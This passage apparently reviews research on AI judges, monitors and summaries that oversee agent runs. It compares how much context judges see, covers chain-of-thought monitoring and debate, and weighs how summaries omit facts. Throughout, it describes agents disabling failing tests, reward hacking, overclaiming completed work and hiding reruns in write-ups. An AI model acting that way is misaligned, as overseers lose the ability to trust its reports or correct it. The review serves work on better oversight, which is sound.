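A judge that approves actions in advance must reread its record at every step, so a longer record means more reading each time. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra context helps. They used 100 runs, containing 4,897 tool calls, by security-testing agents that had permission to probe some systems and not others. Five professional testers judged whether each call stayed within the limits in the user's request, and by majority vote 7.7% did not.

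Eight models then judged every call from five versions of the record. The shortest contained only a set of general rules and the proposed call. The researchers then added the user's request, the agent's earlier calls, and summaries of what the tools had returned. The last version contained the whole run so far, including the agent's reasoning. They scored each judge by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where R is the recall and the precision P is the share of flagged calls that were violations. The human testers averaged 0.78 when scored against one another.

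The user's request mattered most. The judges caught between 60% and 94% of violations when they saw it, but the median judge caught 0.5% without it, because the general rules don't specify which systems the client has put off limits.

The value of showing a judge more of the record than just the request depended on the model. The table gives F1 for five of the judges, with the cost of judging 1,000 calls in brackets.

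| Judge | Request and proposed call | Plus earlier calls | Plus summarised outputs | Whole run so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.53 ($1.38) | 0.64 ($3.22) | 0.64 ($4.81) | 0.66 ($6.01) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.55 ($4.20) | 0.59 ($9.76) | 0.59 ($16.56) | 0.60 ($17.64) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.52 ($0.77) | 0.52 ($1.15) | 0.57 ($2.58) | 0.54 ($1.77) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 ($2.03) | 0.49 ($4.37) | 0.48 ($7.51) | 0.50 ($8.07) |
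| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.50 ($1.15) | 0.41 ($2.11) | 0.38 ($3.16) | 0.36 ($3.83) |

Four of the eight judges, including Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini, scored best when they saw only the request and the proposed call. Three scored best with the whole run and one with summarised outputs. Summaries saved little money because the same model had to read the tool outputs to summarise them. For Qwen, the summarised version cost more than the whole run.

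A longer record also changed the mix of mistakes Opus made. With only the request and the proposed call, Opus caught 94% of violations, and 39% of its flags were correct. With the whole run, it caught 84%, and 46% of its flags were correct. Over the 4,897 calls, that means about 38 more missed violations and 194 fewer false alarms. If a missed violation does more than about five times as much harm as a false alarm, Opus is the better judge with the shorter record, despite a lower F1. GLM improved on both measures when it saw the whole run.

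Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination once, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be due to chance. They also didn't test whether text planted in tool outputs could mislead the judges, so these scores don't show how much protection Anthropic gains by keeping tool outputs from its judge in Claude Code.

Judging every call from the whole run becomes very expensive when runs are long. If each step adds s tokens and the judge rereads everything at each of N steps, it reads about sN²/2 tokens in total. The runs in ScopeJudge averaged 49 calls, and GLM could judge every call in a run of that length from the full record for about 29 cents. A run of 400 calls would require roughly 67 times as much reading, before any discount for text the model has already processed. If the judge saw only the request and the proposed call, the cost would rise about eightfold.

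### The last screenshot, all of them, or a selection

Agents that operate websites and phones produce a screenshot at nearly every step, so their full records are especially large. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people label the runs of six web agents on 300 tasks and compared several AI judges' verdicts with those labels. One existing method used the last screenshot, and another used all of them.

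The paper's own method, WebJudge, selects screenshots. A model first lists what the task requires, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. The judge receives the high-scoring screenshots and the list of the agent's actions. The table shows each method's agreement with people when all three used OpenAI's o4-mini model. Operator was an OpenAI agent whose runs often exceeded 100 screenshots.

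| Screenshots shown | Average agreement | Agreement on Operator's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| All | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| Selected | 85.7% | 83.7% |

On the longest runs, agreement fell sharply for the judges that saw the last screenshot or all of them, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high even at 80 steps. Some of WebJudge's advantage came from other differences, because the judge with all the screenshots also received the agent's final reply, which often contained false claims, and didn't receive the list of actions. The percentages also overstate how well the judges did. People counted only about 30% of the runs by four of the agents as successful, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have agreed with them on about 70% of those runs.

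In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge built on the same pattern agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, or 86%. It wrongly passed 7 runs and wrongly failed 14.

Selection takes extra computation, because a model has to process every screenshot to decide which ones matter. Xue and colleagues trained a small model to do this, which cut calls to the larger model to two per run and raised average agreement to 87.0%.

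Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, isolated the effect of the number of screenshots more cleanly. They collected 931 phone-agent runs with human labels and tested six judging methods on five models. Their own method, the simplest, gave the judge the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots spaced evenly through the run. With GPT-5-mini, it was right on 90.8% of runs, compared with 83.8% when given only the last screenshot. A method that included every screenshot scored 90.6% and used 21,900 tokens per run, about six times the simple method's 3,500. WebJudge scored about three points lower than the simple method and used twenty times as many tokens.

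The researchers also kept the total number of pixels fixed and varied how many screenshots shared them, so showing the judge more screenshots meant showing each in less detail. GPT-5-mini scored 90.3% with 12 screenshots, 90.8% with 48 and 86.7% with 192.

Sampling steps at even intervals suits phone tasks because an action's result often stays on the screen for several steps. In the payment test, it would probably miss step 212, as random sampling would, so the judge would also need the full list of actions.

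### Cutting a log to 50,000 characters

Phan and colleagues' system, which shortens each log to fit within 50,000 characters, did better at locating failures than AgentRx, which calls a model several times for each run. Both systems used GPT-5-mini as the judge and were tested on 73 failed runs in which people had marked where the agent went wrong. On 44 runs by a general-purpose assistant, the judge came within three steps of 83% of the marked failures with the shortened logs, against 45% with AgentRx. On 29 customer-service runs, the figures were 82% and 59%. Judging all 73 runs cost $0.42 and took about half an hour with the shortened logs, compared with $2.46 and nearly four and a half hours with AgentRx.

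This isn't evidence that shortening a log makes a judge more accurate. The customer-service logs averaged about 36,000 characters, so many fit within the limit without being shortened, and the new system still did much better on them. Its advantage there probably came from its prompt and from judging the run as a whole. Phan and colleagues never tested the same judge on the uncut logs, so they didn't measure how shortening affected its accuracy.

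The tests also included no successful runs. One judge, DeepSeek-v4-flash, reported a problem in all 44 of the assistant's runs, but a judge that always reports a problem would get the same result. The test of whether the judge could locate the problem is more informative, although the judge could name several steps with no penalty for wrong guesses.

The program's patterns for labeling steps "warning" or "error" weren't enough on their own. They detected a problem in 57% of the assistant's failed runs and 31% of the failed customer-service runs. In many failures, as at step 212, every individual step appears to succeed.

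When Phan and colleagues' company used the system on its own agent, most of the reduction came from trimming the very large outputs of a few log queries. It may therefore be safe to cut much of a long log while keeping the steps where the agent makes decisions intact.

### Why more text can make a judge worse

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found an unusually clear case of distraction. Experts labelled 1,302 web-agent runs for success, side effects and whether the agent repeated itself without making progress. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini the agent's actions and reasoning, and varied what it saw of the final web page: a screenshot, a text outline, both or neither.

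The judge assessed success about equally well with either view of the final page. Its F1 was 0.71 with the screenshot, 0.72 with the outline and 0.71 with both, compared with 0.67 with neither. But it noticed only 17% of the repetitive runs when it saw both views, compared with 59% when it saw neither. The final page gives little evidence of whether an agent repeated itself, and adding it seems to have drawn the judge's attention away from the list of actions, which shows the repetition.

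*How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* reports more generally that AI monitors often do better with less information.

The full record may also be too long for a model to process at once, which Xue and colleagues give as one reason why judges struggle when given every screenshot. Even when the record fits, a model may not use all of it equally well. Phan and colleagues cite a 2023 study, *Lost in the Middle*, on how a model's attention degrades in long inputs. The fault at step 212 of 400 is close to the middle. The study predates the current generation of models, so a current judge may not miss that fault, but the study is still a reason to test the judge with faults at different positions.

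A longer record also gives the agent more room to explain itself. In one run that Lù and colleagues examined, a user asked for a search filter. The agent tried several times, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. Even an accurate history can mislead a judge, because a call that looks like a violation on its own may look normal after forty similar ones. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 81% of the violations in ScopeJudge when it saw only the request and the proposed call, but only 43% when it also saw the earlier calls.

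These problems may shrink as models improve. In ScopeJudge, the two most accurate judges, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, were among the three that scored higher with the whole run than with less of it, while GPT-5.4-mini did worse with each addition to what it was shown. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, and the newest ones in that test date from the first half of 2026. A developer who upgrades the judge should compare full and shortened records again, since a record that was too long for the old model may suit the new one.

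### Whether the agent's reasoning helps

Most current agents write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI make the strongest case for letting judges read this reasoning. They looked for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, for example by switching off a failing test. They found that a judge reading a coding agent's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and outputs. The judge could also be less capable than the agent, as when GPT-4o monitored the stronger o3-mini.

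OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents tests of how well reasoning text supports this kind of oversight. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the tests compare judges that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or everything. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, reports that judges improve further when they also have full access to the model's outputs.

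According to *Learning to Be Monitored*, a passage in a model's explanation can help a judge detect a behaviour even if it doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. If the shop's agent wrote "the check keeps failing, so I'll turn it off" before step 212, a judge could use that as a lead and confirm from the edit that the agent turned the check off, without knowing whether the sentence gave the agent's real reason.

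*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also found that judges did much worse without the reasoning. The models answered questions that contained a hint, and the judge had to work out whether the hint had influenced the answer. Some final answers didn't mention the hint, although the reasoning before them referred to it openly. But the actions in these examples were written answers. An agent's tool calls contain more evidence, so the gap might be smaller for a coding agent.

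On ordinary questions of whether the agent succeeded, reasoning text has helped much less. When Wang and colleagues added it to a record of three screenshots, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 87.3% to 88.9%, while Qwen2.5-VL's stayed at 84.0%. Lù and colleagues found that reasoning could mislead the judge. In one case, a user had asked for the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened an item from the first row, but its reasoning placed the item in the second. The judge had no screenshot to check this against and accepted it.

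These findings are compatible because the judges were looking for different things. An agent's reasoning can reveal what it was trying to do when its actions leave that unclear. But it is poor evidence that the agent succeeded, because an agent that has misread a page will describe its mistake as a success. A judge should therefore use the reasoning to decide what to investigate, and rely on tool outputs or the final state to establish what happened.

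*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose how much better a judge performs when it sees the reasoning than when it sees only the actions. If that difference shrinks, either the reasoning has become less informative or judges have become better at interpreting actions. In both cases, developers would have less reason to work hard to preserve readable reasoning.

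### Letting the judge inspect the result

A judge that can open the files or query the database itself doesn't have to rely on a written record. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AJ-Bench* on 516 runs from 155 tasks, which involved searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing office documents. For the files, databases and documents, they replayed the agent's actions to recreate the final state, then let a judge explore it with tools. The same models also judged the runs without tools.

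Averaged over the tasks, tools raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.72 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.64 to 0.77 for DeepSeek-v3.2. They added 31 points for GPT-5-mini and 25 for DeepSeek on presentations, but only 2 and 6 on databases. Much of this difference is probably because a list of clicks and keystrokes gives little idea of how a slide looks, while a database log already contains the commands and their results.

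Tools didn't make up for every difference between models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them. The F1 scores also need some caution, because a judge that passes every run scores 0.67 if half the runs are successful. GPT-5-mini scored about the same with tools on files and databases, so its F1 score alone doesn't show whether it could tell good runs from bad ones.

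Giving the judge more turns with the tools helped on all the tasks where Shi and colleagues tried it, and most of the benefit came from the first few. Raising the model's reasoning effort helped less reliably. GPT-5-mini scored 0.72 at low effort, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high, and DeepSeek did no better with its thinking mode on. Showing judges more views of the same document didn't always help either. They did best with screenshots alone on text documents, and with screenshots plus a text outline on spreadsheets.

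Inspection requires a working copy of the environment. Shi and colleagues gave each office-document run its own cloud computer, but doing this for thousands of runs a day would be expensive. Some environments, such as a client's live network, are impossible to copy.

The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In Mohammadi's test set, 175 of the 300 faults left the correct refund or referral in place, so a judge that only compared the final outcome with the correct one would have missed them. It would have caught the other 125, including the 75 wrong refunds that no one could detect from the reply alone.

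### Choosing a record for the payment test

A judge needs the full trajectory to confirm that an agent followed a procedure, such as checking eligibility before every refund or never touching a forbidden file. The same goes for judging progress through a long task. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) asks AI judges to decide, for every step of a computer-use run, which of dozens of subgoals the agent was pursuing and whether it made progress. Its final design, chosen after many others were tried, gives the judge the entire trajectory in a single request.

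A selected record works better when the judge must decide whether the agent achieved a visible result or whether one proposed action breaks a stated limit. Most of the trajectory is irrelevant to those questions, and the judge may do better without it.

In the payment test, a judge with tools could check the result by restoring the original test and running it to see whether the shop still charges some customers twice. To check the procedure, including whether the agent disabled any checks, the judge needs every edit and command but not the full text of every file the agent opened. It should have explicit instructions to look for disabled checks, since Mohammadi's judge missed most of the subtler faults when its instructions directed it to look for other things. In a separate request, the judge could check whether the steps support each claim in the closing message, because the step-by-step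 judge rarely noticed invented claims.

The developer can also measure this judge's paired discrimination by taking 50 sound runs, disabling a test somewhere in a copy of each, and comparing how often the judge flags the copies and the originals. Repeating this with a shorter record would show how much shortening helps or hurts the judge's performance. The planted edits should vary in wording and position, and should include some that an agent has really made. Otherwise, the judge may turn out to be good only at finding edits the developer invented.

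## What summaries of agent runs leave out, and who writes them

In the earlier example, where a reader may overlook the decisive step 212 in a long log, the summary was the better choice if it included that step more than about 63% of the time. The closest measurements of that rate come from comparisons of models' summaries with the originals in medicine and science, and from studies of what coding agents report about their own work.

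### Four ways a summary goes wrong

Suppose a model summarises the run in which the shop's agent switched off the check for double charging. The model might omit that edit or invent a rerun of the original test. It might also overgeneralise from "the payment test passes" to "payments work", or present the agent's guess about the cause of the fault as a finding.

Overgeneralising is common in summaries of research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a quantity ("75% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a result into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the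 model and the prompt. Claude models broadened them least, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ reliably from the originals in this respect. For medical articles that experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

Telling the model to avoid inaccuracies made things worse, multiplying the odds of a broad conclusion by about 1.9 compared with a plain request for a summary (coefficient 0.640). Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its text is, to zero instead of 0.7 cut the odds by 76%.

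These models date from early 2025 or before. A change of tense can matter in a summary of an agent's run. Changing "the test passed at step 213" to "the test passes" would imply that the test still passes after whatever the agent changed in the next 187 steps.

People also drop uncertainty when they write summaries. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the recorded consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy, followed by plain errors and then by uncertain statements recorded as certain. In one case, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

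### Error rates in clinical summaries

Clinical notes are a useful comparison because, like summaries of agent runs, they condense a long, untidy record for a busy professional who will act on them. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note, on recordings of eight acted consultations. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, factual inaccuracies 8.3% and inventions 7.8%.

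Four doctors rated how serious each error was, from 1 to 5. Only 5.3% of omissions averaged 4 or more, compared with 17.6% of inaccuracies and 18.8% of inventions. But omissions were so frequent that they still accounted for most of the serious errors. As a share of all errors, serious omissions came to

0.838 × 0.053 ≈ 0.044,

and serious errors of the other two kinds to

0.083 × 0.176 + 0.078 × 0.188 ≈ 0.029.

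Omissions were therefore about 60% of the serious errors.

Each scribe also tended to write notes of the same length, however long the consultation was. A consultation of about 11 minutes produced roughly as long a note as one of about five. A summariser that did the same would write no more about a run of 4,000 steps than about a run of 400.

Three other studies also found more omissions than inventions. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten physicians on a tool that summarises patients' records. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* assessed 100 summaries by GPT-4, and *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 drafts of discharge notes.

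| Study | Summaries | Omissions | Inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draper and colleagues | 56 | 83.8% of errors | 7.8% of errors |
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 | 46 comments | 5 comments, including other factual errors |
| *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* | 100 | In 47% of summaries | In 42% of summaries |
| *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* | 50 | 6 cases | 1 case |

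Omission rates vary widely, partly because the researchers tested different models. Kahl and colleagues studied a tool that used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could process only 8,192 tokens, so it sometimes didn't receive the relevant notes. The studies also used different standards for what a summary should contain, and an omission rate means little unless that standard is written down first. When Fox and colleagues asked two models to grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric and a different pair of models, kappa rose to 0.66.

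People also write incomplete summaries. The researchers checked whether each of the six items missing from the discharge drafts appeared in notes that six physicians had written without the model. In 21 of the 36 comparisons, the physician had left out the same item, which suggests that most of the items were minor. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians gave the AI's version a higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases, partly because it did not leave out important information.

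### Why an omission is harder to notice

Invented details in a summary are easier to catch than omissions because the reader can see them and check them. One of the discharge drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from it deleted the passage, and only the least experienced left it in.

Fox and colleagues tested how well AI judges detect missing facts compared with added or altered ones. They built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and one that had a single error. The judge read the consultation transcript with each note, and the researchers measured how often it scored the flawed note below the clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. Across eight judge designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions, asking eight times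 and letting software optimise the prompt didn't produce a usable detector.

The judges in that experiment answered without extended reasoning. A judge from another model family, whose reasoning could not be turned off, caught about 20% of omissions in one design while wrongly flagging less than 4% of clean notes. That judge was still much better at catching added and altered facts than omissions, though better models may narrow the gap.

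The difficulty extends beyond medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can tell what someone has removed from a text. They did poorly, and they did worse when fewer passages were missing. This is a problem for a developer who may need to detect one missing step out of 400. The suggested explanation is that a language model works by attending to pieces of text, and a gap contains no text to attend to.

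Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In an experiment cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though only a quarter to a third of either. Perhaps that is because a physician knows what a message about a new drug should mention. A developer reading a summary of an agent's run has no such expectation about a particular step. Reviewers in these experiments could also usually consult the original, whereas an overseer who has only the summary has nothing to compare it with.

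### What coding agents report about their own work

An agent that writes a closing message is summarising its own work, whereas scribes and chart tools summarise what other people did. Several studies from late 2026 have compared such messages with the logs.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more such claims. A claim counted even if it only overstated the evidence, so 37% is not the rate of outright falsehoods.

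They also classified 339 claims that agents had corrected or withdrawn after a user objected. Of these, 69% overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository and the pull request it was meant to update had not changed. Another reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. Both agents had done real work and had real test results, which made their reports more convincing. The classification covers only errors that a user noticed, so we can learn little from it about errors that nobody challenged.

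A similar problem arises when agents review documents. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of code or text. In two-thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those runs (more than half of all runs) it didn't tell the user. The agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as those that had opened every file. Agents that could delegate to sub-agents covered more files but still gave misleading reports.

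An agent can also mislead without making a false statement. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that both models reran nearly identical experiments when they struggled, so that luck would raise their scores. Claude Fable 5 wrote in its transcript that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups described the models' methods in detail but did not make clear how little those methods achieved or how much they owed to earlier work.

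Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The same is true of "all tests pass".

### Changing the author

A separate model that summarises the log isn't reporting on its own work, but it can still repeat the agent's account, because the log contains the agent's explanations as well as its actions. Instructions can reduce that risk. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have a model condense each coding run into four fields: the goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path. They tell the model to describe observable actions and not to infer whether the work was correct. They didn't measure omissions, because their purpose was to predict benchmark scores from a small number of tasks. But a required field for edits would make the change to the payment test harder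 to leave out than a free-form paragraph would.

A program that only copies lines from the log can't invent anything or overgeneralise, but it can easily omit something. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a code checker called Biome and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". It saw that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and it reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear alongside error messages. The extract was accurate, but the filter would have hidden any such messages from the agent.

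For the payment test, a better filter would copy every edit made to a test file, and a separate model could then explain those edits in context.

### When an overseer can rely on an interested party

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), an economics paper by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, shows that a decision-maker can sometimes learn everything relevant from a report by someone who wants a particular decision. A seller, for example, knows a product's quality and may be vague about it, but can't lie because the buyer can verify what the seller says.

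Applied to an agent, let q be the quality of its run. The agent reports a set R of possible qualities, and since it can't lie, R must contain q. A precise report names only q, and a vague one includes other possibilities. A sceptical overseer assumes the worst that is consistent with the report and acts as if the quality were min R. Because q is in R,

min R ≤ q.

The agent therefore can't make the overseer think the run is better than it is. The agent does best by reporting q exactly, or at least by ruling out everything worse.

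"All tests pass" can be true even if the agent has disabled a test. A sceptical developer would assume that it had, so an agent that had left the tests alone would want to add "I changed no test files". The absence of that sentence would then be evidence that the agent had changed them. If the developer instead gave vague reports the benefit of the doubt, an agent with bad news would gain by leaving it out.

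For this to work, the overseer must be able to verify claims, and must know both the agent's interests and what the agent could have disclosed. With the full log, the overseer can verify many claims. For example, a search for edits to test files would quickly expose a false denial. Knowing what the agent could have disclosed is much harder, because a 400-step run can go wrong in many ways, and a developer who has never thought about disabled tests won't notice that the report doesn't mention them.

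The argument also assumes that the agent knows the quality of its work and chooses its words to get approval. A model that has lost track of its edit at step 212 will omit it no matter how sceptical the developer is. A sceptical developer would still avoid approving a bad run, but would also reject sound runs with incomplete reports.

Some evidence suggests that agents' reports are more reliable when they admit failure than when they claim success. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents built or improved other agents, compared the agents' final reports with the records of their runs. All nine reports that the records contradicted had claimed completion, four of them for code that had never run in its final form. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. That sample is small enough that the true error rate could still be as high as 13%,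 but it seems sensible to believe an agent's bad news more readily than its good news.

### Whether two opposed models can replace reading

Milgrom and Roberts also considered cases with several interested parties. If the parties' interests are opposed enough, the decision-maker may need less knowledge and scepticism, because one side has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. AI researchers have tested a version of this idea, called debate, mostly on reading-comprehension questions.

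In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two models a story and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations, which a program checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

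Some of that gain might come from hearing any informed argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters to separate this effect from the effect of opposition. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Opposition therefore helped, although judges also learned a good deal from a single advocate.

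Later results were more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate again beat a single adviser assigned a side at random. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but it did not consistently help when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

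Debate worked best when the debaters had information the judge lacked, as they would if they had the log and the overseer had only a summary. But the judges in these experiments were given a clear question and a choice of answers. A developer doesn't start with a question as specific as "Did the agent disable a check at step 212?" One of the debaters would still have to read the run to find that step.

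Debaters can quote the edit, but they can't quote a passage to show that no later step repaired it. The developer can instead ask the model defending the run to quote the step that restored the check. If the model has searched the whole log and can't quote one, the developer has good reason to conclude that no such step exists. This is the same sceptical inference from silence, but it is safer here because the developer knows exactly what to ask for.

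### Summarising the summaries

In February 2025, Anthropic described a system that condenses very large records to help monitor how people use Claude's ability to operate a computer. The overseers were looking for misuse by customers, but the design would also suit a search for careless work by the agent. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains the system in detail.

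A model first summarizes each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens. Each summary has a fixed structure covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the language used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. This second stage can reveal harm that no single interaction shows. For example, one request to click a button might be part of a website test, but a long series of such requests might come from a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

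The report on each user grades the potential harm and cites representative interactions. Anthropic's staff use the grade to decide which reports to read. A reviewer who agrees that a report suggests a violation opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The model also has instructions to flag harms nobody listed in advance, which is how it caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

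To test the first stage, staff compared summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful. These figures are high for a 2024 model, but they apply to one question about one interaction at a time. The raters could also count only the omissions they noticed.

Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the second stage is harder to measure. Reviewers opened the originals only after a report had raised suspicion, so they could identify false alarms but would seldom find a violation that the report had missed. Losses from the two stages can also compound. If the first stage keeps a decisive fact with probability r₁ and the second keeps what it receives with probability r₂, the fact reaches the reader with probability r₁r₂. With r₁ = 0.98 and r₂ = 0.80, that is 78%.

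### Following a label back to the log

Transect, the AI Security Institute's timeline software, builds its account of a run in five stages. It numbers the agent's outputs in order, selects the attempt to analyse, scans it, stores the results in tables and draws the report. Some of its scanners copy recorded events, such as messages from a human operator, without using a model. Others ask a model to label what the agent was doing, using categories the analyst defined in advance.

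Pilditch and colleagues examined a run that produced a research paper and had a model label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. The five labels agreed for 82% of the outputs. This agreement shows that the labels are stable, but they could still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake five times. The researchers would need labels from human experts to establish accuracy.

The labels can also leave out behaviour, because each output could carry only one main label. Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising", but the agent may have formed few hypotheses or formed them while doing something else. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as weak evidence that the behaviour was absent. They also warn that the labels on sub-agents describe what the main agent asked the sub-agents to do, which may not be what they did.

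In the payment run, step 212 might be correctly labeled "testing", with a link to the edit beside it, but the developer would have no particular reason to click the link.

### Checking a summary against the run

With links, an overseer or another model can look for the support for each claim in a summary. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this for agents' reports, using their classification of common errors to decide what to look for. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they gave the same model the log and simply asked whether the report contained any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct.

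Checking a summary's claims against the log can't reliably find omissions. The detector could reasonably accept "All tests pass," for example, because the log supports it. Finding omissions also requires checking the log's contents against the summary.

Fox and colleagues found that omissions are detectable only with this reversal. Their method lists the facts that the transcript establishes, then checks whether the note contains each one. One version, which checks the facts separately, caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes. Another, which does everything in a single request, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both versions still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere.

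For a coding agent, a program could produce much of the list without a model. It could find every edit to a test, every command that failed and every file the agent deleted. The checker could then verify whether the summary accounts for each one. In the payment run, step 212 would be on the list because it changed a test file, whether or not anyone thought it important.

A summary can also mark its own gaps. In *AbsenceBench*, models did substantially better when a placeholder showed where text was missing. A line such as "steps 205 to 230: 19 file reads and one test edit not described" would take little space and give the developer a reason to open the log.

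Another option is to commission a second summary and compare the two. If each summariser keeps a decisive fact with probability r and they make mistakes independently, both omit it with probability (1 − r)², which is 1% when r = 0.9. Mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between them is c, the probability becomes

(1 − r)² + c r(1 − r),

or 5.5% when c = 0.5. The discharge notes are a warning on this point, because physicians working alone left out 58% of the items that the model had left out. Two summarisers with the same idea of what is dull will skip the same steps. It would be better to give the second one a different task, such as listing everything in the run that would count against approval.

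To measure how often the summaries fail, which none of these checks does, the developer can reuse the copies of runs with planted faults from the judge's test, have the summariser condense them, and count how many of the faults appear in the summaries. If 45 of 50 do, the estimate of r is 0.9, and the true value probably lies between 0.79 and 0.96. If the assumptions about the reader hold, even 0.79 is well above the 0.63 at which the summary became the better choice.

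The number of omissions depends on what the developer accepts as reporting a fact. The developer should write down beforehand what each summary must report, and count a line such as "updated the payment test" as an omission.
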